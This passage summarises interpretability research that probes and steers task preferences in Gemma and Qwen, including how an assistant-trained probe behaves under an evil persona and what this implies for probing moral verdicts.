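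The researchers then gave Gemma an evil persona, whose preferences correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. A probe that read only the assistant's preferences should have had a similar negative correlation with the persona's, but the correlation was +0.24. The probe also scored harmless replies 4.52 points above harmful ones for the assistant, but 1.15 points below them under the evil persona. A comparison probe trained on a separate model that only encodes text didn't reverse in this way.

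Adding the direction to one task and subtracting it from the other changed which task Gemma chose. Averaged across six personas, the chance of choosing the favoured task rose from about 5 to 95 per cent over the range of steering strengths. So a direction learned only from the assistant can influence whichever character the model is playing. If moral verdicts work the same way, a probe trained on the assistant would have a large $\beta_P$ even though it read a state that drives the model's judgments.

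Gilg and colleagues considered whether the probe only tracked compliance with the persona prompt. They think this is unlikely, partly because steering could make the model choose tasks that went against the prompt. However, steering didn't work on Qwen with the methods they tried, and probes hardly transferred between the default assistant and a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be a sadist. Preferences may be more separate across personas in larger models, or when the personas are created by training.

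They also found several probes at right angles to one another that all predicted the assistant's preferences. If the same is true of moral verdicts, removing one probe's direction might not change the answer to "Is this wrong?" because the model still has the same information elsewhere. An unchanged answer would then be weak evidence that the probe had read the wrong source.
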